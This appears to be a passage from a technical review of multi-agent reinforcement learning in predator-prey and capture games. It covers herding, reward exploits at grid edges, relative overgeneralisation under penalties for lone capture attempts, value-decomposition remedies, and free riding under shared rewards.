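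Some games reward both contact and capture. In *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), eight pursuers hunt 30 evaders on a 16-by-16 grid. Tagging an evader earns 1 point. Catching one earns 30 points and removes it from the game, but at least two pursuers must surround it. Every pursuer receives the same reward and loses 0.1 points per step. The episode ends when the pursuers have caught every evader or after 500 steps.

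Suppose that one evader remains and that a single pursuer can tag it on every step. Tagging then brings in 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 points per step, while a catch pays about 30 points and ends the episode. If γ is the discount factor and the time limit is far off, the value of tagging indefinitely is

0.9 + 0.9γ + 0.9γ² + … = 0.9 / (1 − γ)

This comes to 18 points when γ is 0.95, so the pursuers should catch the evader. When γ is 0.99, it comes to about 90 points, so they should leave the evader alive and keep tagging it. The two options are worth the same when γ is 0.97. Whether killing or repeated tagging is better therefore depends on how much the pursuers value later rewards, even when the points for each event stay the same.

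Paying only for kills removes the reason to keep a captive, but it also gives beginners fewer rewards to learn from.

### Sparing the herd

Even when predators are rewarded only for kills, a live prey can be worth more to them than a dead one if it can breed. In *A Sustainable Ecosystem through Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ritz, Ratke and colleagues (2021) trained predators in a two-dimensional world where the prey flee by a fixed rule. Each catch earns 10 points, split equally among the predators close to it, and predators receive no points for leaving prey alive. A prey can breed only when it sees no predator and enough time has passed since it last bred. Predators that catch too little can starve.

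In a demonstration with two predators and at most six prey, the predators could not hunt at first, and all the prey survived. Then they hunted well and left none alive by the end of the episode. Finally, they learned to leave about two alive.

Ritz and colleagues measured herding by the share of episodes that ended with one to ten prey alive. This is weak evidence of restraint, because a mediocre pair of predators could also leave that many survivors. The predators' movement is better evidence, because they always accelerated at full power early in training but later alternated between waiting and racing after prey.

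Even a selfish predator can get more reward by holding back. If only one prey is left, a predator that catches it now gets 10 points and nothing afterwards. If the predator instead keeps away for k steps while the prey breeds, and then catches both parent and offspring, it gets 20 points, which have a discounted value of 20γᵏ. Ritz and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so in this simple case waiting gives more reward if it takes no more than 68 steps. Some of their tests made prey wait longer than that between births (100 to 300 steps), but a prey that has already waited long enough can breed as soon as the predator is out of sight.

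In those tests, Ritz and colleagues compared a single learning predator with two hand-written ones. One always chased the nearest prey, while the other did the same until only one prey was left, then stopped to let it escape and breed. The learning predator caught the most prey in all but one case, while also keeping more of them alive. A designer who asked for a predator that chased constantly would therefore not have foreseen herding, but Ritz and colleagues built the world to find out whether it would appear.

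Herding is riskier with two predators, because a prey that one spares may be eaten by the other. Let V be the value of sparing the last prey if the partner also spares it, and p the probability that the partner takes it. If the predator gets nothing when its partner takes the prey, sparing pays only when

(1 − p)V > 10

If each predator expects the other to be greedy, both should rush for the last prey. This is a tragedy of the commons, in which individuals acting in their own interest destroy a resource they all need. Ritz and colleagues found that their predators could avoid it. They suggest that a predator learns as much when its partner catches the last prey as when it does so itself, since the rewards stop either way. This could explain how both predators learn that running out of prey is bad, but not why neither grabs the last one first, unless both had already become restrained enough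 to make p small.

Herding disappeared when the predators started with few prey and little time before they starved, because they could not wait for the prey to breed. Ritz and colleagues started them with ten, five or two prey, and let them go between 200 and 2,000 steps without a catch before starving. Among pairs that started with two prey, those with plenty of time herded most often, and those with very little did not herd at all. Starting with many prey can also make predators slower to learn herding, because they collect a lot of points before the prey run out.

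If waiting means death, eating the last prey could be a starving predator's best option, so overhunting may not be a learning trap. Researchers could test this by putting predators that have learned to herd into the harsher world and seeing whether they outscore the ones that overhunt.

Starvation can also stop predators from learning to hunt. With 500 steps to live, the slowest predators failed in 88 to 96 per cent of episodes, depending on how close they had to be to share a catch. With 1,500 steps, they failed in 6 to 29 per cent. Ritz and colleagues think the shorter life left them too little time to learn to catch prey. The wolves had a similar problem, but here the time limit cut the practice short.

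### Coexistence in a corner

Lopez Ruiz (2026) trained predators and prey on a walled grid of 150 by 150 squares for a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Ecosystem Simulation for Environmental Policies using Reinforcement Learning*. Prey ate grass, predators ate prey, and both could reproduce. The two species took turns learning, with one's policy fixed while the other's changed. Predators gained points for killing prey, having prey nearby and reproducing, and lost points for dying and for each time step.

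Lopez Ruiz then tested the trained policies in 50 runs of up to 2,000 steps. A coexistence score between 0 and 1 measured whether both species stayed viable and in balance. The agents never received this score as a reward. Three pairs of predator and prey policies gave very different results:

| Policies | Where predators caught prey | Mean coexistence score | Runs with both species alive at the end |
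|---|---|---|---|
| First training run, second cycle | Across the grid | 0.381 | 31 of 50 |
| First training run, third cycle | Across the grid | 0.370 | 4 of 50 |
| Another training run, third cycle | Mostly near one corner | 0.782 | 48 of 50 |

The policies with the best coexistence score depended on the edges of the grid. The prey crowded into the bottom-right corner, and the predators converged on them. Lopez Ruiz suggests that the corner protected the prey because predators could approach from fewer directions. It also gave the predators a dense supply of food. A standard population model, which assumed the animals were evenly mixed, had predicted the grid would support only about 1.3 predators. The same kind of model gave an equilibrium of 158 when fitted to the best run.

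The prey's behaviour is closest to a reward exploit. They gained safety from a wall that exists only because the simulated world has to end somewhere, which defeats the purpose of a simulator meant to inform environmental policy. This classification is tentative because the test requires comparing returns against the same opponents, and the coexistence score is not a return. It was the researcher's measure of success, and neither species was trying to raise it. Judged by that score alone, the corner policies would have looked like the best model of an ecosystem, but maps of where the animals went revealed the problem.

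The policies in the middle row of the table failed in the opposite way, because their predators hunted too well. The predators tracked prey all over the grid, which looks much more like the intended role, but both species died out in 25 of the 50 runs, and only the predators were left in another eight. Lopez Ruiz blames the agents' limited observations, which distinguished only 540 situations and did not include the total number of prey.

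The training settings probably contributed as well. Lopez Ruiz used a discount factor of 0.95, at which a reward 100 steps away keeps 0.6 per cent of its value, compared with 37 per cent at the 0.99 that Ritz and colleagues used. Training episodes also lasted no more than 500 steps, whereas in tests both species survived together for about 1,430 steps on average. The predators would therefore rarely have experienced the collapse they were causing. If overhunting brought more reward than restraint within 500 steps, it was also a reward exploit, even though it looked like ordinary hunting.

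### A species that gains by eating less

Hunting can disappear more completely when the reward does not depend directly on kills. In *Learning strategies for optimised fitness in a model of cyclic dominance*, Yu and Jack (2025) studied three species that eat one another in a circle: A eats B, B eats C, and C eats A. The species live on a grid that wraps around at the edges, with at most one individual per square. Individuals that have not eaten for a long time breed at only 2 per cent of the normal rate, so A cannot survive long without B.

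Only species A learns. Its reward is the share of squares it occupies, or −1 if that share falls below 5 per cent. The learning algorithm adjusts how readily A's members eat and move, and how strongly they favour the direction with the most prey, the fewest predators, the most empty squares or the most members of their own species.

Every best strategy Yu and Jack found had zero preference for moving towards prey. When individuals often died of natural causes and the grid was sparse, species A did best by avoiding its predators and spreading into empty squares, where it could breed. When the grid was crowded, avoiding predators was enough. Members of species A still ate prey they happened to be next to, but at 60 per cent of the other species' rate in the sparse grid and 40 per cent in the crowded one.

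This happens because the food chain is circular. When A eats less, more of B survive and eat C, which is A's predator, so fewer of A get eaten. Moving towards prey would undo this by reducing the number of B and allowing C to recover. In one comparison, Yu and Jack halved A's eating rate and left its movement random. C's share of the grid fell from 17.1 to 11.8 per cent, while A's rose from 17.1 to 20.5 per cent, even though the proportion of A's members in the hungriest state also rose, from 74 to 77 per cent.

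This strategy has a limit. If A stops eating altogether, B multiplies until C dies out. B then has no food, and eventually all three species die out. A therefore has to eat enough of B to keep its own predator, C, alive.

A's behaviour is an unforeseen solution if the designer wanted a large, lasting population and expected A to be a hunter. The case is unusually clear because the algorithm could have given A a preference for moving towards prey, but the best strategies included none. Researchers already knew the underlying effect as "survival of the weakest", so it would surprise only a designer unfamiliar with it.

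The result applies to a rule shared by the whole species, because Yu and Jack did not let individuals learn separately. An individual that eats returns to its full breeding rate, while a larger C population harms every member of A. If each individual learned a rule to maximise its own number of offspring, hunting might become worthwhile again.

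## Penalties that teach predators not to attempt a joint capture

Yu and Jack's species stopped chasing because chasing earned less reward than the alternatives. In the grid capture game, predators can also give up on a capture that earns more than any alternative, if the team loses points when one predator tries to catch prey alone. Böhmer and colleagues compare this to two hunters who have cornered a dangerous animal, where attacking alone risks serious injury. The penalty should make the predators attack together, but it can teach them never to attack.

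Researchers call the cause relative overgeneralisation, a term Böhmer and colleagues take from a 2006 paper by Panait, Luke and Wiegand. An agent avoids a good joint action because the action scores badly on average while the agent's partners are still acting at random.

### Two predators beside one prey

Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *UneVEn*, reduce the problem to two predators standing next to a prey that does not move. Each predator can move left, move right or catch. The team's reward depends on both choices:

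| | Partner catches | Partner moves |
|---|---|---|
| Predator catches | +r | −p |
| Predator moves | −p | 0, and the episode continues |

Let π be the probability that the partner catches, and v the discounted value of carrying on after both have moved. On average, the predator's two options are worth

catch: πr − (1 − π)p

move: −πp + (1 − π)v

Moving is not free, because the whole team pays when the partner tries alone. Catching looks worse than moving when the first value is below the second. Collecting the terms in p and dividing by π gives

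r < p(1/π − 2) + c, where c = v(1/π − 1)

Early in training, the predators' estimates of future value are close to zero, so c is too. With r = 10 and p = 2, the condition becomes 10 < 2(1/π − 2), which holds when π is less than 1/7. For example, if the partner chooses to catch one time in ten, catching earns an average of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 points, while moving earns an average of −0.2. The predator therefore learns to move, even though a joint catch is worth 10 points.

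A partner that chooses evenly among its three actions chooses to catch one time in three. Moving then looks better than catching only if the penalty is larger than the reward, so these two predators should learn to catch. If the partner chooses to catch more than half the time and c is still zero, no penalty is large enough to make moving look better, because a lone capture attempt is more likely when the predator stays out than when it joins in.

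Expecting more reward later makes the problem worse. If v is 1 instead of 0, attempting a capture looks worse than not attempting one whenever the partner attempts it less than one time in five.

### How avoidance sustains itself

The probability π changes during training because the partner is learning too. Most of these experiments use ε-greedy exploration, in which an agent acts at random with probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. Gupta and colleagues started ε at 1 and lowered it to 0.05 over the first 250,000 or 500,000 steps.

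Suppose an unlucky run of lone attempts early in training leads both predators in the example to rate catching below moving. Each now attempts a catch only through random exploration, so π is ε/3. Once ε drops below about 0.43, π is below 1/7 and catching really is worse on average, so further experience tends to reinforce the low estimate. When ε reaches 0.05, each predator attempts a catch on one step in 60. An attempt then averages −1.8 points and a move −0.03, and both predators attempt a catch together on only one step in 3,600.

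If one predator never attempts a capture, the other can only lose by trying, so mutual avoidance is a Nash equilibrium. It is also a learning trap, because a joint capture would give both predators a higher reward. The wolves that crashed into rocks recovered with more training, but here recovery becomes less likely with more training as exploration declines.

### The penalised grid

Böhmer and colleagues ran the grid capture game with penalties from 0 to 2 points for each lone attempt. They compared several ways of estimating how good a joint action is:

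- Independent Q-learning gives each predator its own estimates and treats the others as part of the environment.
- Value decomposition networks (VDN) estimate a value for each predator's action and add the values together.
- QMIX combines the separate values in a more flexible way, but a rise in one predator's value can never lower the team's.

Without a penalty, VDN did as well as Böhmer and colleagues' method. As the penalty rose, VDN's results varied more between runs, and at 1.5 points it failed completely. At 2 points, all three methods in the list finished with a return of 0, the score predators get if they never try to catch anything. The best possible return was 40.

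Based on the two-predator example, we would not expect such a complete failure at a penalty of 2 points. But in the grid, a predator can lose points many times in one episode by attempting a capture when no partner is near. Gupta and colleagues warn that their thresholds do not carry over to such games. In a stricter version that requires three predators for a capture, they found that VDN stopped learning at a penalty somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of the capture reward. In the two-predator example with random partners, the threshold is 100 per cent.

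Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that predators avoiding capture attempts typically all crowd into a corner of the grid, but they did not measure how often this happens. A plausible reason is that staying away from prey prevents accidental capture attempts during exploration. Their version of the game also deducts 0.1 points per step, so waiting out a 200-step episode loses about 20 points, which is a poor result even under the penalised reward.

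### Why adding up separate values fails

VDN has a problem that more accurate estimates would not solve. Let f₁ and f₂ be the values it assigns to the two predators' actions, with C for catching and M for moving. To match the rewards in the example, VDN would need

f₁(C) + f₂(C) = 10

f₁(M) + f₂(M) = 0

f₁(C) + f₂(M) = −2

f₁(M) + f₂(C) = −2

The first two lines add up to 10 and the last two to −4, but both pairs contain the same four terms, so no set of numbers can satisfy all four lines. Training can only find the closest fit, which depends on how often each combination occurs, so a partner's random behaviour lowers the value of catching.

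QMIX has the same problem. Catching raises the team's reward from −2 to 10 if the partner catches, but lowers it from 0 to −2 if the partner moves. QMIX cannot represent an action that helps in one case and hurts in the other. Without a penalty, catching never hurts, so the problem disappears.

VDN is restricted in the values it can represent, but it can still easily represent predators that always catch when they are side by side, since it only has to assign catching a higher value than moving. Böhmer and colleagues also note that the method can represent the best policy but may be unable to learn it.

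More exploration is not enough by itself. In *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained two agents on a single-move game with three actions each. The best pair of actions earned 8 points and the second best 7.9, but the team lost 12 points if only one agent chose its half of the best pair. The agents acted entirely at random during training, so they saw every combination equally often. QMIX still learned to choose the pair worth 7.9. This lost only 0.1 points, but in a hunt the safe alternative to a capture may earn no reward.

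A theorem in *ConcaveQ* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) extends the criticism to every method that, like QMIX, never lets a rise in one agent's value lower the team's. As the number of agents grows, the share of situations in which such a method can identify the best joint action may become arbitrarily small. The theorem assumes that the best actions are spread evenly across situations, with no pattern. In hunting, similar positions usually call for similar moves, so the theorem probably overstates the problem there.

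### Coordination graphs

Böhmer and colleagues' own remedy, published in 2020, gives pairs of predators a value of their own. In a coordination graph each predator is a point, and a line between two points means that the method estimates a payoff for every combination of those two predators' actions. The value of a joint action is

Q = average of fᵢ(aᵢ) + average of fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

where aᵢ is predator i's action, the first average covers all the predators and the second covers all the linked pairs. The pair term can hold the values 10, −2, −2 and 0 from the example without any conflict.

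Because each predator's best action now depends on what the others choose, the predators exchange messages with their neighbours before acting. Each predator tells its neighbour the best value it could contribute in response to each action the neighbour might take. After several rounds of messages, each predator picks the action with the highest total value. In the grid game, this takes a few thousand calculations per round, far fewer than checking every joint action.

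When Böhmer and colleagues linked every pair of predators, all the runs solved the game at a penalty of 2 points. When they linked the predators in a line, a ring or a star, some runs found nearly the best policy and others scored 0. They suggest that in the failed runs, the first lucky captures happened between unlinked predators. This is plausible, since eight predators form 28 pairs and a line links only seven. After enough penalties the predators stopped trying to catch prey, so the linked pairs never had a success to learn from.

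QTRAN, an earlier method that estimates one value for the whole team's joint action, also learned the task but needed much more experience. It has to learn values for a huge number of joint actions, while the graph learns values for pairs of agents and uses the same network for every pair.

The graph also lets predators share information while they hunt, which complicates the comparison. Böhmer and colleagues tried another game in which one predator could catch prey alone, but a coin toss at each step decided whether a catch earned or lost a point. Only a predator near one corner could see the result. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN could at best learn to herd prey into that corner before catching them. With a graph, one predator could watch the corner and share what it saw with the others. The graph did much better even though this game had no penalty for failed teamwork, so communication may also explain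 some of its success in the penalised game.

Li and colleagues' method learns how strongly to link each pair of predators instead of having the designer set the links. As the penalty for lone attempts rose, the predators gave more weight to distant teammates, which fits their greater need to gather before attacking. One version uses the links only during training, so the predators can hunt without exchanging messages. Li and colleagues report that their approach also overcame relative overgeneralisation.

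### Experience from easier tasks

Another remedy is to make the partner catch more often during training, which raises π directly. Gupta and colleagues do this by training on several versions of the game at once. At the start of each episode, their method draws six sets of rewards close to the real ones. Some of these versions have weaker penalties, so the predators learn to hunt in them first. Early in training, the predators choose most of their actions using what they have learned from these versions. The method uses the resulting joint captures to update its estimates for the real game too, and gradually returns to choosing actions for the real game alone.

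Gupta and colleagues tested their method with eight predators and three prey, where at least three predators must catch at once for a capture. Needing a third predator makes captures much harder to discover by chance, because if two partners each catch one time in six, independently, both do so only one time in 36. A capture earned 1 point, and the penalties ranged from 0.004 to 0.016. VDN solved the game at the lowest penalty but failed at 0.008 and above, while Gupta and colleagues' method solved it at every penalty. A version that explored only with the real task's preferred actions failed at the higher penalties, which is good evidence that the full method succeeded because of the borrowed experience.

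Shi, Liu and Peng (2022), in *CURO*, use a curriculum, which trains agents on easier tasks before harder ones. In the predator-prey games it had just one easier task, the same game with no penalty:

1. Train the predators without the penalty until their results level off.
2. Copy their value estimates into the real task, along with the replay buffer of stored experience.
3. Continue training with the penalty switched on.

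Carrying the replay buffer over to the new task keeps the old successes in the training data until new experience replaces them. Otherwise, the first penalties in the new task could wipe out what the predators have learned. Shi and colleagues found that the curriculum worked less well without this step.

With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 2, QMIX failed on the two-predator capture game. QMIX with the curriculum solved it, as did Weighted QMIX, which gives more weight in training to joint actions that look promising. When Shi and colleagues required three predators for each capture, with 16 predators and 16 prey on a 16-by-16 grid, only QMIX with the curriculum succeeded.

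One reason to restore the penalty is that predators trained with a weak one can remain careless. Gupta and colleagues trained predators using several methods with a penalty of 0.004, then tested them with penalties of 0.2 and 0.5. Predators trained with their own method coped, but those trained with VDN and two other methods did not, because they had never learned to avoid failed attempts. In StarCraft combat tasks, Shi and colleagues found that agents trained with a penalty for losses took less damage while still winning nearly every battle.

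StarCraft's default benchmark reward can also hide this problem, because it has no penalty for losing one's own units. With that reward, VDN and QMIX can solve nearly all of the benchmark's tasks. When Gupta and colleagues made losses count as much as kills, both methods failed on many maps, including one the benchmark classes as easy. Success with the default reward is therefore weak evidence that a method can learn risky teamwork.

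Both remedies require knowing what to make easier. Gupta and colleagues' method requires information about which events earn or lose points and how many, and the curriculum requires an explicit penalty that the designer can reduce. Risks that come from a game's physics, such as leaving a gap in an encirclement, have no explicit penalty that the designer can set to zero.

### Harsher penalties and newer methods

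Later work has raised the penalties well beyond the original 2 points. The current version of Huang and colleagues' paper, which discusses research from 2025, tests predators with penalties of 4 and 5. Their method, POW, trains an extra network to recognise joint actions that might be the best available. The networks that control the predators then learn only from those joint actions, so failed lone attempts no longer drag down the value of catching. Huang and colleagues report these average returns over five runs, where 40 is the best possible:

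| Method | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 0 | 0 |
| VDN | 0 | 0 |
| QPLEX | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted QMIX, centrally weighted | 16 | 8 |
| Weighted QMIX, optimistically weighted | 8 | 0 |
| ResQ | 40 | 0 |
| QMIX with POW | 40 | 40 |
| VDN with POW | 40 | 40 |
| QPLEX with POW | 40 | 40 |

QPLEX and ResQ add joint-action terms to the separate values. Their in-between scores probably average perfect runs with complete failures, rather than reflecting moderate success in every run. Two perfect runs and three failures would average 16, and one perfect run and four failures would average 8. This fits the trap, since predators that start catching prey together should keep doing so, and those that stop should not start again.

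Larger networks helped some competing methods in this game, but QMIX still failed, so POW's success is not due to its extra size alone. POW adds about 15 to 20 per cent to training time. Huang and colleagues also prove that their method recovers the best policy if the extra network learns accurate values. This is hard to achieve in practice, because a network cannot learn the value of a joint capture that the predators have never made.

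In 2026, Atif and colleagues compared predators that chose actions separately with pairs that took the best joint action from a shared table. On a small grid with faster prey and unlimited stamina, using the joint action cut capture time by 42 per cent. On a larger grid it never helped, because in most cases the predators had never tried the best joint action. Relative overgeneralisation was not the cause, since one predator could capture prey alone and failed attempts carried no extra penalty. But the result does show that a method able to represent teamwork still needs examples of it to learn from.

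The standard grid game can therefore be solved under far harsher penalties than those under which QMIX failed in 2020. The broader problem remains open, particularly in games with continuous movement. Huang and colleagues limit their method to cooperative tasks with a fixed list of actions. Shi and colleagues found signs of the same trap in simulated robots that move continuously, trained by methods that adjust policies directly instead of choosing the action with the highest value.

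### Exploration with one shared network

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that exploration can also undermine cooperation in a game with no prey. They placed 900 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Two agents that cooperate get 1 point each, and two that defect get nothing. If only one defects, it gets 1 + D points and the cooperator loses D points. D ranged from 0.1 to 0.4. A single network chose actions for all 900 agents, and its only input for each agent was the latest actions of that agent and its neighbours.

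Weng and Lee varied how randomly the agents acted during training, then froze the network and measured cooperation while the agents acted with little randomness. With D at 0.25, cooperation was fairly high after training with little exploration and fell steadily as exploration increased. The payoffs stayed the same and training remained stable, but the gap between the network's estimates for cooperating and defecting shrank almost to zero.

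Weng and Lee blame the shared network. Four cooperating neighbours might be a sign of lasting cooperation at one stage of training and a random accident at another, yet the network responds to both cases in the same way. When they added the current level of exploration and the stage of training to its input, cooperation held up as exploration increased, which supported this explanation. Their other test is less convincing. Splitting the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, stopped the decline at high exploration, but these agents cooperated much less to begin with, so the threshold for collapse had to be set at 15 per cent cooperation, compared with 55 per cent for the single network.

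The incentives may also explain part of the decline, even though the payoffs did not change. In this game, an agent gains D by defecting, whatever its neighbour does. Cooperating benefits an agent only if it makes the neighbours more likely to cooperate later, and random behaviour weakens that effect. Agents trained with this noise could therefore have been right to learn to defect. The capture game has no such incentive to defect, because a predator whose partner is about to catch does best by catching too.

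When predators share a network, an update that makes one less willing to attempt a capture can make all of them less willing, so π falls for everyone at once. But every other pair also learns from one pair's lucky capture. This benefit seems to have been the stronger effect in the grid game, since the coordination graph needed shared weights to learn quickly.

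## Shared reward, free riding and the division of labour

In the grid capture game, moving carries no penalty, so a predator has no reason to leave the hunt to its partners. If hunting takes effort, a predator that shares in the reward for every kill may do better to stand still while the others chase, which is called free riding. Designers usually reward the whole team for each capture to encourage teamwork, but two studies of this approach seem to conflict. In one, predators that shared the reward stopped hunting. In the other, sharing led a pair of predators to divide the work, with one chasing the prey and the other blocking its way.

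### Selfish predators that killed more

Zhao, Tang and colleagues, in *Sharing is Not Needed* (2021), wanted to know whether sharing meat could explain why animals such as chimpanzees hunt together. They trained predators with MADDPG in a game much like simple tag, but changed what the predators gained and lost. A touch killed the prey only one time in five, and only kills earned a reward. Each predator also paid for moving, in proportion to the force it used. For each kill, the predators divided a fixed reward according to their distance from it. Predator i's part was proportional to

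(dᵢ + 1 − k)^(−s)

where dᵢ is its distance from the kill, k is the smallest possible distance between two agents, and s is a "selfish index". For the predator that makes the kill, dᵢ equals k, so the expression is always 1. Suppose its only partner is one unit further away, which makes the partner's expression 2^(−s). If s is 0, each gets half. If s is 1, the killer gets 67 per cent, and if s is 2 it gets 80 per cent. Zhao and colleagues tried seven values, up to 10,000, at which the killer keeps practically everything.

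The more selfish the predators were, the more they killed. Larger selfish teams also killed more, while teams that shared reward equally did no better with extra members and sometimes did worse. A penalty for moving hurt every team, but it hurt the equal sharers most. Even a small penalty made them almost stop moving, and at a cost ratio of 0.01 they no longer earned any reward. The selfish predators still hunted well at the highest penalty. Zhao and colleagues tested every team on prey drawn at random from all those they had trained, so easier prey does not explain these differences.

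Zhao and colleagues also tested whether shared rewards could preserve existing teamwork. They trained selfish predators for 60,000 episodes, then for another 60,000 with either selfish or shared rewards. The predators that switched to shared rewards killed significantly fewer prey than before. They concluded that coordinated hunting with a shared reward is not a Nash equilibrium.

### The free rider's calculation

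Suppose n predators can each hunt or stay idle. Hunting costs c, a kill is worth V, and p(m) is the probability of a kill when m predators hunt. If m others are already hunting, it pays one more to join them when

reward split equally: (V/n) · [p(m+1) − p(m)] > c

reward paid in full to each: V · [p(m+1) − p(m)] > c

reward to the killer only: V · p(m+1)/(m+1) > c

The last line assumes that every hunter is equally likely to make the kill.

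With either kind of sharing, an idle predator receives as much as a hunting one, so hunting benefits a predator only by making a kill more likely. If n predators split the reward, each gets 1/n of that benefit but bears the whole burden of its own effort. If only the predator that makes the kill is rewarded, an idle predator gets nothing.

Take three predators and a kill worth 10 points. Let the chance of a kill be 30 per cent with one hunter, 50 per cent with two and 60 per cent with three. Before costs, joining the hunt is worth:

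| Reward | To the first hunter | To the second | To the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split equally | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Paid in full to each | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| To the killer only | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

If hunting costs 1.2 points, none of the three predators hunts when they split the reward, two hunt when each receives the full reward, and all three hunt when only the one that makes the kill is rewarded. If all three hunted for a split reward, each would average 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 points. But a predator that hunts alone averages 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so all three stay idle and get nothing.

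This matches the order in which Zhao and colleagues' teams gave up. It may also explain why larger teams with a shared reward did no better, since each predator's portion shrinks as the team grows.

However, more kills do not always give the team a higher net reward. With a penalty of 1.2 points per hunter, three hunters earn 6 points and lose 3.6, for a net reward of 2.4. Two hunters earn 5 and lose 2.4, for a net reward of 2.6. Rewarding only the killer therefore attracts a third hunter, who adds 1 point to the team's total but incurs a penalty of 1.2. Zhao and colleagues compared teams by kills without subtracting the penalty for moving, so the selfish teams' lead in net reward may be smaller than their lead in kills.

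### The chaser and the blocker

*Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024) also adapts the particle environment. Its predators and prey move in a square without obstacles, and the first touch ends the hunt. A predator earns 1 point for a capture, loses 1 for leaving the square and is not penalised for moving. When rewards are shared, every predator gets the full point for any capture, whereas only the captor gets it when rewards are individual.

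When the predators could accelerate at least as hard as the prey, a single predator succeeded in 99 per cent of episodes, so teamwork could add little. When Tsutsui and colleagues cut the predators' acceleration to 80 per cent of the prey's, a lone predator rarely succeeded within the 30-second limit, and each additional predator raised the success rate.

To test whether the teams did better simply because they had more predators, the researchers calculated how often predators would succeed if they hunted independently. If one succeeds with probability p, at least one of n succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1, for example, two independent predators would succeed 19 per cent of the time and three 27 per cent. Except for the pair with individual rewards, the learned teams improved on the lone predator by much more than this formula predicts. Sharing rewards therefore helped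 pairs catch prey, but teams of three did about equally well with either kind of reward.

Sharing also changed where the predators went. Tsutsui and colleagues made a heat map for each agent and measured how closely each predator's map matched the prey's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation:

| Slow predators | Individual reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.95 | does not apply |
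| Two | 0.83 and 0.78 | 0.65 and 0.01 |
| Three | 0.41, 0.56 and 0.45 | 0.17, 0.54 and 0.03 |

Both predators in the pair with individual rewards followed the prey, but in the pair with shared rewards, one followed the prey while the other kept to its own areas. Tsutsui and colleagues call the first a chaser and the second a blocker. The contrast is weaker in teams of three, where even the predators with individual rewards followed the prey less closely.

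The blocker does not seem to have been a free rider, although it travelled less far than its partner and a free rider could produce the same map. These predators saved nothing by staying still, and the pair with a blocker caught more prey than the pair of chasers. Blockers also made captures themselves, and tended to catch more prey than chasers in teams of three but less in pairs.

Results from a hand-written pair of predators support this reading. One chases while the other often waits near the top or bottom centre of the square. Against a learned prey, the pair succeeded in 74.4 per cent of episodes, which took 12.9 seconds on average. A lone predator at this speed rarely succeeds, so the waiting predator probably contributes a good deal. Removing it and counting the captures again would show how much.

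Tsutsui and colleagues then asked ten people to control the prey with a joystick, for 50 episodes against each of the five slow teams. More predators again meant more captures and shorter hunts, and the predators again divided the roles only when they shared the reward. The lone predator coped less well with human prey and sometimes stopped in a corner. One reviewer thought the test was of limited value, because a single strategy may work against any prey when everyone can see everything. But because the same ten people faced every team, the test rules out the possibility that some teams looked good only because they had trained with poor prey.

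The finding may depend on the details of the game. Atif and colleagues cited it when they predicted that slower predators would coordinate more, but they found little coordination at any speed.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Tsutsui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of moving | Proportional to force, from zero upwards | None |
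| Shared reward | One fixed sum, split | The full sum to every predator |
| Algorithm | MADDPG | Independent deep Q-learning |
| Effect of a touch | Kills one time in five | Always ends the hunt |
| Main measures | Kills per episode | Success rate and position maps |

The penalty for moving is the factor with the strongest evidence. Zhao and colleagues varied it directly, and as it rose, hunting collapsed among the predators that shared rewards. Tsutsui and colleagues' predators had no movement penalty, so they had no reason to free ride.

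Movement costs can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues' trained predators also got worse under sharing when moving was free. With equal shares and no costs, anything that reduces the number of kills lowers every predator's reward, so no predator could have gained from the change. The decline looks like a failure of learning. The original teamwork could still have been a Nash equilibrium, which only requires that no predator can gain by changing its behaviour alone, whereas here all the predators were changing at once. The zero-cost result needs repeating, because it seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' description of coordination through shared rewards as a special case that arises when moving is free.

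Whether the predators split the reward or each receive all of it should matter only if moving is penalised. Without a penalty, dividing every reward by three changes no decision. With one, a predator in a team of n that receives the full reward is willing to accept n times the penalty it would accept under a split. Zhao and colleagues tried only a split and Tsutsui and colleagues only the full reward, so neither study tests this. Repeating Zhao and colleagues' experiment with the full reward for each predator would test it. In a team of three, the predators that share rewards should then tolerate about three times the penalty before they stop hunting.

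The effect of the algorithm is harder to judge because neither study used the other's. MADDPG's critic takes every predator's actions as input, which should make it easier to work out which predators contributed to a kill. Independent Q-learning doesn't use this information. Shared reward should therefore have worked better for Zhao and colleagues, who used MADDPG, than in the other study, but it worked worse.

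But a critic with full information does not guarantee success. Malenfant and Richards found this in a game without prey, described in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if both doors open. After using the key, an agent therefore has to drop it so the other can use it. It loses no reward by doing so, so neither agent has a reason to free ride. Yet every algorithm they first tried earned the joint reward less often than agents acting at random. Four of them, including VDN and QMIX, learned to drop the key less often than random agents did.

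The difficulty is credit assignment, or working out whose actions earned a reward. The agent that drops the key gets the joint reward only later, and only if its partner has learned to use the key. When Malenfant and Richards told the agents what they had done on the previous step, a simple policy-gradient method began to succeed, while the more elaborate multi-agent methods still failed. Predators in the hunting studies can see one another, so their problem is milder. But a predator that shares every reward is also rewarded for whatever it was doing when a partner made the kill. In a larger team, more of its reward comes from other predators' actions. This could explain both the decline without costs and the sharers' failure to benefit from a larger team.

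*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) reports that drones learned faster and succeeded more often with individual rewards than with a shared one. The paper gives the same explanation, that it is hard to tell which drones contributed to a shared reward. The gap was smaller where rewards were easy to obtain.

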